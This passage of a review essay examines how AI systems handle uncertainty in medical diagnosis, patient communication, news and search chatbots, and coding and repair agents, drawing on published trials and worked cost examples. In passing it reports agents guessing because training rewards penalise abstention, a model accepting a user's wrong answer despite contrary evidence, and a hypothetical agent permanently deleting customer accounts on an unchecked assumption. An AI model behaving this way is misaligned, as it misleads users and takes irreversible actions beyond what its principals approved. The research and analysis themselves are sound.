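Clinicians included the correct diagnosis in their lists more often with AMIE than with search, but they ranked it first about as often. A trial that allowed only one answer would therefore have found almost no benefit over search. Clinicians took about seven minutes to revise a list with either tool.

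Part of the gain may come from longer lists, since a typical list had six entries before any help, seven after search and eight after AMIE. A specialist who judged the lists also rated those made with AMIE as more appropriate, so the extra entries were not just padding. But the trial counted a right diagnosis in eighth place as a success, and that diagnosis would help a patient only if somebody tested for it. McDuff and colleagues also warn that these cases are diagnostic puzzles, unlike most of a doctor's work.

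In a trial reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) directly compared a list with a single suggestion. They gave 101 radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI, and the other three each received one of the kinds of GPT-4 advice below.

| Advice | Gain in accuracy over no AI | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists who followed a wrong first diagnosis |
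|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 5.0 points | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five, likeliest first | 2.5 points | 65% (first entry), 80% (whole list) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong.

This is evidence that a list doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Spitzer and colleagues think that five named options may keep a radiologist from considering others, whereas step-by-step reasoning gives an expert something to check against the scan. In the experiment with 308 people described earlier, explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Radiologists may be better than those participants at spotting a bad argument about a scan.

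The comparison is imperfect, though, because the first diagnosis on the list was right less often than the single diagnosis. The figures for following wrong advice are based on seven cases for the list, five for the single diagnosis and four for the reasoning, and some of those wrong diagnoses may have been more plausible than others. On the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, radiologists with the list scored 96% and those with the reasoning scored 94%. The lists also always had five entries, unlike conformal shortlists, which shrink when the model is confident.

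Other trials of AI help in general have had mixed results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes one by Goh and co-authors in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only the usual resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test this. A later trial found a modest improvement in patient-care tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) also reports a benefit.

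In these trials, doctors often failed to use information the model could provide. Withholding its doubtful suggestions would not fix that, nor would a longer list. Giving a percentage for each suggestion, along with the test that would confirm it or rule it out, might help more, but none of these trials included that.

### What a multiple-choice exam can't measure

Testing models without doctors is cheaper, and researchers often do so with exam questions. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used medical multiple-choice questions to test whether models abstain when unsure. They found that even very accurate models often fail to. Adding an explicit option to abstain made models abstain more safely, and helped far more than altering the questions did. Larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement.

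The finding is useful to anyone designing a form for a model to fill in, because the model is more likely to guess if the form has no "not sure" box. But patients ask questions without listing possible answers or giving the model an option to abstain.

An exam that accepts only a single diagnosis or an abstention also can't measure partial help. Suppose a model estimates that a breathless patient has a 45% chance of pneumonia, a 40% chance of a blood clot in the lung, and a 15% chance of something else. If it must be 80% sure before it answers, it abstains, and an exam that rewards caution gives it credit. A doctor would much rather hear "pneumonia or a clot, and a scan can tell them apart", which covers 85% of the probability and names the next step.

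Exam marking usually doesn't account for the treatment threshold either. A model scores zero whether it picks "muscle strain" for a patient with a clot or "clot" for a patient with a strain, although the first mistake could be fatal and the second might lead only to an unnecessary scan. A better test would have the model give a probability for each condition, then work out what would happen to patients whose doctors acted on those probabilities.

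### Telling patients about the doubt

A doctor who hears "30%" can examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague. Patients can do little of this themselves, so they depend more on how the doctor expresses the doubt.

Bhise, Meyer and colleagues (2018), in *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, asked parents to read one of three versions of a child's visit to the doctor. The physician said outright in one version that they were not sure of the diagnosis, and conveyed the doubt less directly in the other two, for example by listing the likely causes. Parents who read the explicit version thought the physician less competent, trusted the physician less, and expected to be less likely to follow the physician's instructions. Parents responded about equally well to the two indirect versions.

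These results favour a shortlist over "I'm not sure", but only 71 parents took part. They were reacting to a story, so the study can't show which wording is better for a child's health. A parent who takes a list of causes as a sign of expertise may also miss the doubt.

Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, found a more favourable reaction. They showed 111 members of the UK public two videos of a consultation about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. In one video the doctor expressed a good deal of uncertainty, directly and indirectly, and in the other none. About 64% preferred the uncertain doctor, even though that video raised participants' worry by 1.14 points on a ten-point scale. Their trust in the doctor and view of the doctor's competence did not change significantly.

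The two studies' results may differ because Cox's participants saw both a doctor who admitted doubt and one who didn't, and the second may have seemed to be hiding something by comparison. The parents in Bhise's study could compare the doctor only with their usual expectations. Cox's participants were also mostly over 50 and had more education than average.

*In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* argues that the benefits of telling patients something worrying can sometimes justify doing so. One possible benefit is that patients who know their diagnosis is uncertain will come back if they get worse. Cox and colleagues asked about this, but found no significant difference between the videos in how likely people were to seek more help.

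It may work better to tell patients exactly what to watch for, which doctors call *safety-netting*. For example, a doctor might say, "It's probably a virus, but bring her back today if she gets a rash or becomes hard to wake." A parent can check for these signs without medical training. According to *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, a systematic review, patients' reactions to an explicit "not sure" are mixed, but they respond better when the doctor also listens to their concerns. Having a plan for dealing with the uncertainty is associated with greater trust.

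### When patients ask a chatbot

Someone who describes chest pain to a chatbot has to decide whether to go to hospital. Suppose a person with a strained muscle loses 1 point by going, and a person having a heart attack gains 50. Going is then the better choice if the chance of a heart attack is above 1/51, or about 2%. If the chatbot is 95% sure that the cause is a strain and the other 5% is a heart attack, "it's a strained muscle" is bad advice even though it will be right 19 times in 20. Someone who relies on it and stays at home does about 1.6 points worse on average than by going.

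For a person with chest pain, the answer "It's probably a strained muscle" can be well supported and still do harm if they take it as permission to stay at home. "I can't diagnose chest pain" leaves them with whatever they believed before. A hedged answer is more useful when it states the remaining risk and what to do about it, as in "This is most likely a strain, but there's about a 1 in 20 chance that it's your heart, so go to hospital now."

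If nothing the person could add would bring the chance below 2%, it is better for the chatbot to leave out the diagnosis. It can say, "I can't tell what this is, but chest pain like yours needs checking in hospital now." The person then gets the right instruction without a guess at the cause that they could misread as reassurance.

A hedged guess is more useful than no answer to someone with a mild itchy rash and a three-week wait for an appointment. "I'm about 70% sure that this is eczema. A plain moisturiser is safe to try, but see a doctor sooner if it spreads or starts to hurt" gives them something to do while they wait and a way to find out if the guess is wrong.

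## Search and factual questions

Someone looking up a date or an address can usually confirm the answer, whereas a parent with a feverish child can't confirm a diagnosis at home. Checking another source often takes less than a minute, and if the answer names its source, the reader knows where to look. A doubtful answer can therefore be a useful lead even when nobody should act on it alone.

Suppose a reader wants to know which branch of the city library has a certain book. Finding out without help takes 10 minutes. An AI search tool names a branch and links to a catalogue page, which takes one minute to open and shows whether that branch has the book. If it doesn't, the reader still has to do the 10-minute search. A reader who trusts a wrong answer without opening the page goes to the wrong branch and loses an hour.

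| Chance the lead is right | Time after "no good results" | Reader opens the page | Reader trusts the lead | Share who must open the page for the lead to help on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 min | 2 min | 6 min | None |
| 70% | 10 min | 4 min | 18 min | 57% |
| 50% | 10 min | 6 min | 30 min | 83% |
| 30% | 10 min | 8 min | 42 min | 94% |
| 5% | 10 min | 10.5 min | 57 min | It never helps |

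A lead would beat "no good results" whenever its chance of being right was above 10% if everybody opened the page, but only above 83% if nobody did. Real readers are somewhere in between. In Do and Geyer's experiment with biographies, people often didn't open the Wikipedia link, even though their only task was to judge accuracy. Someone who just wants the book may well check less often.

When few people will check, the tool can give the link instead of a guess and say, "I'm not sure which branch has it, but this catalogue page should show you." Nobody can then act on a wrong branch name, and a reader who follows the link does as well as the careful reader in the table. This works only if the page is quick to read. With a 90-page PDF, a guess helps the reader find the right line.

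Naming the source also exposes the most common kind of mistake. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news in six languages. Over 70% of the errors came from finding nothing relevant or from using the wrong source. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a question about India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC's Hindi article put it at 7%, but the model found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. The answer "An industry site gives 10–12%" would have been true and shown the reader that the figure didn't come from the BBC.

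A link doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim, though. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites research from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that about one in nine factual claims in the AI summaries above Google's search results lacked support in the cited sources. Most of the unsupported claims had no citation, and a small fraction were fabrications.

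### Wrong answers that nobody asked for

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how unhedged wrong answers affect people who can decline to answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*. The researchers chose details that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, got wrong almost every time. In the first four experiments people could ask for the model's answer, and in the fifth they saw it automatically.

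| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice appeared unasked) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (advice appeared unasked) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Only the second experiment measured confidence. Average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake, and from 38 to 74 when money was. Across the experiments with no money at stake, people with AI answered 9% of questions correctly, compared with 28% for people without it. Some people with AI therefore got questions wrong that they would have got right without it.

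When money was at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10. The averages for the last experiment imply that people without AI lost about 4 cents over the six questions, while people with AI lost about 39. Declining every question would have cost nothing. People who had to ask for the AI's advice did so less often when money was at stake, but even then, people with AI declined to answer far less often than people without it.

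These experiments measure the harm of wrong answers given without a hedge, not what a hedge would have done. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people's rate of declining to answer falls as much when the AI is usually right. They also counted a tentative "green?" as an answer, so their figures can't show whether AI made people less likely to hedge.

### Chatbots that stopped declining

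NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests how leading chatbots respond to false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2025 with a year earlier. As chatbots gained web search, the rate at which they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, and the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard (2025) adds in the accompanying press release that the combined rate of false claims and non-responses fell from 49% to 35%, so correct rebuttals must have risen from 51% to 65%.

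Non-answers fell by 31 points, while right answers rose by 14 and wrong answers by 17. If nothing else changed, about 45% of the new answers were right. Giving such answers instead of none helps readers only if the harm from a false claim is less than about 82% of the benefit from a correct rebuttal. The harm is probably greater than that for someone who might pass the claim on.

The comparison depends heavily on the choice of month, however:

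| Month | Correct rebuttal | No answer | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| June 2025 | 60% | 12% | 28% |
| July 2025 | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| August 2025 | 65% | 0% | 35% |

The June figures come from a monthly report by NewsGuard (2025), and the July figures from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). A comparison that ended in July would have shown chatbots declining to answer 26 points less often, correctly rebutting false claims 24 points more often and repeating them only 2 points more often, which is an excellent trade. The tests cover only false claims, which change from month to month and vary in difficulty. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that searching the web and answering more often also made the chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts.

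NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. It gives no rate for declining to answer. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots, which debunked them about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search results left a falsehood entirely unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries shown above those results. The comparison favored ordinary search results, because a page passed if it had one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood, even though a reader might open a different link.

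Google objected that many of the "failed" replies gave useful context and links for people to learn more. This is again the argument that an answer can be useful as a lead, and it depends on how many people follow the links. Microsoft instead stopped Bing from showing an AI summary for the failed queries that NPR sent it. Giving no AI answer does less harm in a search engine than in a chatbot, because people still see the ordinary results.

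NPR also found a hedge that came too late. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point* and went through the details. *Le Point* had never published the story, which came from a fake video in the magazine's style. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, so readers who stopped before then got a wrong answer with no hedge.

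Waiting can help with recent news. In a trial by the British fact-checkers Full Fact, some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, though others kept giving wrong information. A chatbot that says "This claim appeared yesterday and I can't find any independent reporting yet" lets the reader know that it may be worth asking again.

### Questions without an answer

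Half of the questions in the NPR test had a false premise. One was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. No answer to such a question can be right, but "I don't know" leaves the false belief in place. A useful reply explains what is wrong with the question and what the answerer can still offer. The table shows both for the six kinds of problem in *AbstentionBench*. The table's first three questions come from the test set in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026).

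| Problem | Question | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | "It hasn't taken place yet." |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | "None. They give birth to live cubs, usually two to four." |
| Unclear meaning | What is the capital of Georgia? | "Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the US state." |
| Missing details | How much paint do I need for my bedroom? | "Roughly a litre per coat for every 10 square metres. How big are the walls?" |
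| Out-of-date knowledge | Who runs the museum now? | "It was Ana Ruiz in March. I have nothing more recent." |
| Matter of taste | Which is the best Beatles album? | "Many critics pick *Revolver*, but it depends what you like." |

Most of these replies need no percentage. The reply about Georgia covers both places, so it is certain to include the right answer if the asker means either one, and the asker can immediately pick the relevant half.

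Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2025 or earlier on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Abstention ranged from nearly all questions in a set of "known unknowns" to almost none in a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, and the reasoning models often noted the uncertainty as they worked but still gave a definite final answer. The test counts both refusals and partial answers as abstentions, so "I can't answer that" passes the tiger question just as the reply in the table does, and a high score doesn't mean the replies were useful.

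Commercial chatbots still had trouble with false premises in early 2026. Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in some of their news questions. Four leading models answered 88% to 96% of the ordinary questions correctly but only 19% to 70% of the altered ones, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. Noticing a false premise and giving a correct answer were partly separate skills. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59% and answered 70% correctly, because its searches often found the true facts.

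Wagner (2026) found in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* that a model's confidence mostly doesn't drop when a question makes no sense. In five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but it separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. On real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false premise, the latter figure was 0.50 to 0.58, close to chance. Probes of the models' internal states did better on the Reddit questions, at 0.69 to 0.78, so the models held some information that their confidence didn't reflect.

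A stated confidence can be well calibrated for questions whose assumptions are true and still mislead when an assumption may be false. Suppose a guest asks a friend when the last bus leaves. The friend is 80% sure that it leaves at ten past eleven if the route still exists, but there is a 25% chance that the company has scrapped the route. The chance of a bus at ten past eleven is then 60%. A guest who needs 67% to justify waiting should take a taxi, but would wait if the friend just said "80%". Saying "80%, if they still run that route" would at least let the guest know to check whether the route still runs.

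Telling a model to look for false premises can also make it challenge sound ones. In Wagner's test, Llama 3.1 8B openly challenged none of the false premises without such an instruction. With it, the model challenged 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound ones, in one case denying that the ointment Neosporin is an antibiotic. When the instruction applied only to questions that a probe flagged, the rates were 42% and 14%. About a quarter of the questions in the full Reddit collection have a false premise. At that rate, only about 30% of the challenges would be justified with the instruction alone, and about 50% with the probe.

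Even with the probe, a flat "your question is wrong" would be mistaken half the time. It is safer to give a conditional reply, such as "I can't find any sign that this happened. If it did, the most likely reason is..." Someone whose premise was sound still gets an answer. But this form is a bad choice when the premise is propaganda, because the second sentence would lend support to the falsehood. The models were also small, and Wagner doesn't claim that the pattern holds for much larger ones.

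### Search agents and partial evidence

A search agent is a model that decides what to look up, which pages to open and when to stop. Xie and colleagues gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on the other half from 54.7% to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, caused most of that fall. Without it, correct abstention drops only from 52.7% to 50.2%, while accuracy still rises by nearly 13 points. Search seems well worth using for most of these models, even though it doubled the computation needed for each correct response.

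Models abstained more often when the search results contained evidence against the question itself, but training can make them abstain less. *EchoSpec* (2026) examines a common reward for search agents that gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score. Within 100 training steps, one model's abstention rate on questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%. Repetition also easily misled the agents, so a reply that cites several sources may really have only one. When eight pages repeated a false claim, they filled the top results, and only 20% to 31% of searches reached the original evidence.

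A search often turns up relevant passages that don't contain the answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave four open models such passages, usually after a wrong answer in the same conversation.

| Model | Abstained, passages on the topic only | Abstained, partial evidence | Abstained, answer in the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 58% | 43% | 1% |
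| Qwen3.5 | 42% | 28% | 1% |
| gpt-oss | 32% | 21% | 2% |
| Nemotron | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Partial evidence made three of the models more likely to answer, sometimes without good reason. When the earlier wrong answer was worded "The answer is X", 53% of the answers they gave on partial evidence repeated it, compared with 30% when it was worded "My best guess is X, but I'm not sure". Hedging early in a conversation can therefore help the model as well as the user, because it makes the mistake easier to correct later.

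The user's wording mattered too. "I'm certain the answer is X. Please confirm it" raised abstention on partial evidence by 38 points for gpt-oss and 15 for Qwen3.5. Some of that increase is probably the models sensibly declining to confirm what they couldn't verify. But gpt-oss also lost 12.6 points of accuracy when the evidence contained the answer, largely because it abstained. Nemotron hardly ever abstained, and accepted the user's wrong answer 49% of the time despite having the evidence. Users who want the truth should leave out their guess. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that he asks chatbots to look at the evidence and sources again, and that the second reply is usually better.

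Like human readers, agents also don't always open the page that matters. When Pagadala and colleagues put a page with the answer at the top of the first search results, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of searches. Showing them the key passage directly raised accuracy by a further 35 points for Qwen3.5 and 18 for Nemotron. Quoting the relevant sentence beside a link might help people too, though this experiment didn't involve any.

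In 19 of 51 searches, Nemotron had the decisive passage from the start, kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds, and returned nothing. Returning nothing is worse than saying "I don't know", because the user can't tell whether the answer doesn't exist or the software broke. A designer could reserve the last round for a short report, such as "I ran out of searches. The best lead is this 2019 council report, which I haven't confirmed."

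## Writing and repairing code

A programmer can often check suggested code by running it, which is quicker than finding a second source for a date or waiting to see whether a treatment works. But programming tools offer guesses many times an hour, so even a few seconds of reading each time adds up. A coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands itself, may also act on a guess instead of stating it.

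Suppose a code editor suggests the next few lines whenever the programmer pauses. Reading a suggestion takes 5 seconds, and accepting it saves 30 seconds. If the programmer accepts one in four, each suggestion saves 0.25 × 30 − 5 = 2.5 seconds on average. Now suppose that one suggestion in every hundred contains a bug that the programmer accepts without noticing and later spends 600 seconds fixing. That adds an average of 6 seconds of work per suggestion, so each one now loses the programmer 3.5 seconds on average.

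If automatic tests catch every fault immediately and take up no time, the gain returns to the full 2.5 seconds. If the programmer still needs a minute to fix each fault the tests catch, the gain is 1.9 seconds, and the tests have to catch about 65% of the faults for the suggestions to be worth showing.

### Hiding suggestions that programmers would reject

In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied two weeks of work by 535 Microsoft programmers who used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type. The programmers saw about 100 suggestions per hour of coding. At that rate, gaining 2.5 seconds per suggestion saves about four minutes an hour, while losing 3.5 seconds wastes about six.

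The researchers derived a threshold for showing a suggestion. The chance that the programmer will accept it should be at least

(reading time + waiting time) / (time to write the code − time to edit an accepted suggestion).

If a suggestion takes 5 seconds to read, involves no waiting and saves 30 seconds when accepted, the threshold is 17%. Hidden faults raise it. In the example, 4% of accepted suggestions contain a fault, and programmers lose an average of 24 seconds per accepted suggestion as a result. Accepting one then saves only 6 seconds on average, so the threshold becomes 83%.

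Mozannar and colleagues could not predict reading and writing times well, so they predicted whether programmers would accept each suggestion and hid those they would probably reject. They tested this on past records, in which programmers had accepted 22.5% of suggestions. The last column of the table applies the example's 5 and 30 seconds to their results and does not account for hidden faults.

| Suggestions hidden | Hidden suggestions that programmers had rejected | Share of all accepted suggestions lost | Time saved per 100 suggestions |
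|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 175 seconds |
| 25.3% | 94.7% | 6% | 261 seconds |
| 52.9% | 91.3% | 20% | 301 seconds |

Hiding about half the suggestions saves the most time here, even though it also hides a fifth of the ones programmers wanted. It would raise the acceptance rate to about 38%. Mozannar and colleagues give 45.6%, but they expect that figure to be too high, and their formula subtracts too few of the accepted suggestions that the filter would have hidden.

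A filter based on acceptance doesn't remove suggestions with hidden faults, because programmers accept them. It can also favor less useful suggestions. The researchers trained a model to predict acceptance and used it to choose how much of a correct solution to show for each of 164 problems. When the programmer had already written the first line or more, the model selected the first fifth of the solution or less on over 60 problems, and a single token on at least 40. People are more likely to accept a short piece of code, but it saves them less work.

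The filter also has no information about what the programmer is doing. In a smaller set of records, 21 programmers had noted their activity, such as thinking or checking a suggestion, and adding these notes raised the accuracy of the predictions from 62% to 84%. A programmer who is stuck might welcome a suggestion that would irritate someone in the middle of a line. Mozannar and colleagues therefore recommend a keyboard shortcut that reveals hidden suggestions, so that programmers are distracted less but can still decide what to see. They couldn't tell from their test whether programmers would finish their work sooner.

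### Marking the doubtful parts

A code suggestion can be mostly right and still contain a wrong line, and hiding the whole suggestion loses the good lines too. *R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) presents a way to mark only the doubtful parts. The system generates several versions of the code with a model and treats each as something the programmer might want. It then shows one version, with the markings that would be most useful on average across all of them.

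In their simplest illustration, an unmarked token earns 1 point if the programmer keeps it and loses 1 if the programmer deletes it. A marked token earns 0.7 or loses 0.3, because the programmer will check it either way. If the chance of keeping a token is *p*, the token is worth an average of 2*p* − 1 unmarked and *p* − 0.3 marked. Marking is therefore best when *p* is between 30% and 70%. Above 70%, the system should show the token unmarked, and below 30%, it should leave the token out. A single suggestion can contain bare answers, hedges and gaps.

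In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested code highlighting with 30 programmers. Each completed three short tasks, all starting from code that contained mistakes. One task had no highlights, one highlighted the tokens to which the model had given a low probability, and one highlighted the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit.

| | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely edits |
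|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (10-minute limit) | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster when highlights marked code likely to be edited than when they marked low-probability tokens. The speed advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could have been due to chance. Highlighting low-probability tokens did badly partly because it often flagged harmless choices of wording, such as the name of a new variable.

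The likely-edit highlights were also unusually good, because the researchers had other programmers correct the same code and highlighted whatever at least four out of six had changed. A real tool would have to predict the edits to code that nobody had corrected. The programmers using the highlights preferred shading to exact percentages, which they thought might distract them. That makes sense when a mark only has to show where to check and the programmer can test the code immediately.

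In one of the tasks, converting numbers to base 7, the only highlighted token was an unwanted "0". Deleting it made the code pass every test the programmers had, but the code still failed in one unusual case that neither the highlight nor the tests caught.

### Repair agents that hold back

More recent research also covers agents that repair a bug on their own and give a developer the finished change, called a *patch*, to review. Reading a patch can take many minutes, which are wasted if the patch is wrong. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested two filters on Google's internal repair agent. One reads the bug report before the agent starts and abstains if the agent seems unlikely to succeed. The other runs tests on each finished patch, then asks a language model to describe what a correct fix would look like and judge the patch against that description.

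The agent made 20 attempts at each of 174 bugs that people had reported. The last two columns of the table are based on the assumptions that a developer spends 15 minutes reviewing one attempt per bug and that a correct patch saves either two or four hours of work.

| Filters | Bugs left | Patches that were right | Right patches, one per bug | Net hours saved at 2 hours each | Net hours saved at 4 hours each |
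|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 | −4 | 35 |
| Bug reports only | 39 | 21% | 8 | 7 | 23 |
| Both, lenient | 33 | 29% | 10 | 11 | 30 |
| Both, stricter | 25 | 35% | 9 | 11 | 29 |
| Both, strictest | 12 | 53% | 6 | 10 | 22 |

If a correct patch saves two hours, it is worth reviewing any patch with more than a 12.5% chance of being correct, so reviewing unfiltered patches wastes time and every filter helps. If it saves four hours, the threshold falls to about 6%, and developers do best by reviewing every patch. The strictest filter has by far the highest success rate, but it isn't the best choice in either case.

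The success rate also doesn't show how many good repairs the filters discard. The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in its 20 attempts. The published figures imply that only about 17 of those 47 passed the filter on bug reports, so the system abstained on nearly two thirds of the bugs it could have fixed. Some of these losses were small, since the agent fixed those bugs only once or twice in 20 attempts.

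*Is Your Automated Software Engineer Trustworthy?* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) tested similar filters on 642 patches by many agents. Of these, 237 were correct and 405 were wrong. With filters on both the requests and the patches, developers would see 191 correct patches and 142 wrong ones. The filters raised the share of correct patches from 37% to 57%, but they also removed 46 correct patches.

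If each review takes 15 minutes and each correct patch saves two hours, these filters would do slightly more harm than good. They discarded 309 patches, of which 15% were correct, above the 12.5% needed to justify the review time. Showing every patch would save about 15 hours more than filtering. But that assumes reviewers reject every wrong patch. If they let through one in fifty, and each of those later wastes ten hours, filtering would save about 38 hours more than showing every patch.

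The models in this test, from mid-2025 or earlier, tended not to reject patches. GPT-4.1 rejected only 9% of the wrong ones. OpenAI's Codex, an agent that could read the surrounding code, rejected 61% of them, but also 17% of the correct ones.

Both filters give the developer a yes or a no, although Google's also scores each patch. A tool could use such scores to rank the patches instead of hiding some of them. A developer with an hour could then read the top four, and one with a more urgent bug could go further down the list. Cambronero and colleagues mention that a team could review only as many patches as it has time for, but they didn't test whether developers work better with a ranked list than with a filter.

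### How far tests can be trusted

When a test has already removed the worst guesses, a shortlist can be more useful than a stricter filter. Google's results for another 50 bugs are an example. Automatic tools had found these bugs and supplied a test that reproduced each one. Among patches that passed this test, the first one shown was an acceptable fix about half the time. Having a language model judge the patches raised that to as much as 65%, but when a developer could look at four patches that had passed the test, at least one was acceptable 74% of the time.

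The other half of those first patches passed the test but still weren't acceptable. Cambronero and colleagues suggest one reason is that a patch may stop two parts of a program from interfering with each other by making one wait, which fixes the fault but slows the program too much.

Public tests of coding agents have a similar weakness. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches that had passed the checks in SWE-bench, a widely used set of real problems from open-source software. Some were wrong, and correcting for them lowered the agents' success rates by 4.5 percentage points on average. In the example with the editor, tests restore the gain only if they cover the relevant fault.

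An agent can write a test along with its patch, as in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026). The developer can then see the bug appear without the patch and disappear with it. The paper's system originally often passed over patches that came with tests, so the researchers built a version that prefers them. A test written by the same agent is weaker evidence than one from the developer, because an agent that has misunderstood what the developer wants may make the same mistake in both the patch and the test.

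### Asking, assuming or stopping

No test can settle what a vague request means. Suppose a developer tells an agent to "clear out the old customer accounts". The agent is 80% sure that "old" means closed accounts, but the word could also mean accounts nobody has used for a year. The agent can ask, stop without asking, or go ahead on its best guess.

Suppose the developer needs 2 minutes to answer a question from the agent. If the agent simply stops instead, the developer spends 20 minutes working out what was missing and starting again. Reading a note like "I took 'old' to mean closed" takes half a minute. If the agent archives the wrong accounts, a developer who has read the note can restore them in 5 minutes, but without the note, finding and repairing the mistake later takes an hour. If the agent permanently deletes the accounts, rebuilding them takes ten hours.

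| What the agent does | Average cost at 80% | Confidence needed to beat asking |
|---|---|---|
| Asks | 2 minutes | – |
| Stops without asking | 20 minutes | Never better |
| Archives the accounts and states its assumption | 1.5 minutes | 70% |
| Archives the accounts and says nothing | 12 minutes | 96.7% |
| Deletes the accounts and states its assumption | 120.5 minutes | 99.75% |

When an agent archives a set of accounts and leaves a note, the result works like a hedged answer because the developer can still reverse the decision. After a permanent deletion, the developer no longer has that choice, so the same note only explains what went wrong and the result is no better than an answer without a hedge.

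Even with an "undo" command, a change is harder to reverse once other people start building on it. If that happens before the developer reads the note, undoing the change might take an hour instead of 5 minutes, and the agent would need to be 97.5% sure to go ahead without asking. The risk of error also grows with each assumption. An agent that makes five independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being right, has only a 59% chance of getting them all right. Before starting a long task, it may be better for the agent to ask about the assumptions that most of the work depends on.

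### What happens when agents ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of asking. A model rewrote 500 well-described software problems, leaving out much of the detail. Some agents had to work from the short version alone, while others had to question a simulated user who had the full description. Asking raised the number of problems solved by up to 74%. With Claude Sonnet 4, it brought the success rate to 89% of what the agent achieved with the full description.

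The simulated user answered every question immediately and could say which files to change, so asking was easier and more useful than it often is in practice. The agents that couldn't ask also had no instruction to state their assumptions. The experiment therefore shows that asking works better than guessing silently, but not that it works better than making a reversible change and clearly stating the assumptions behind it.

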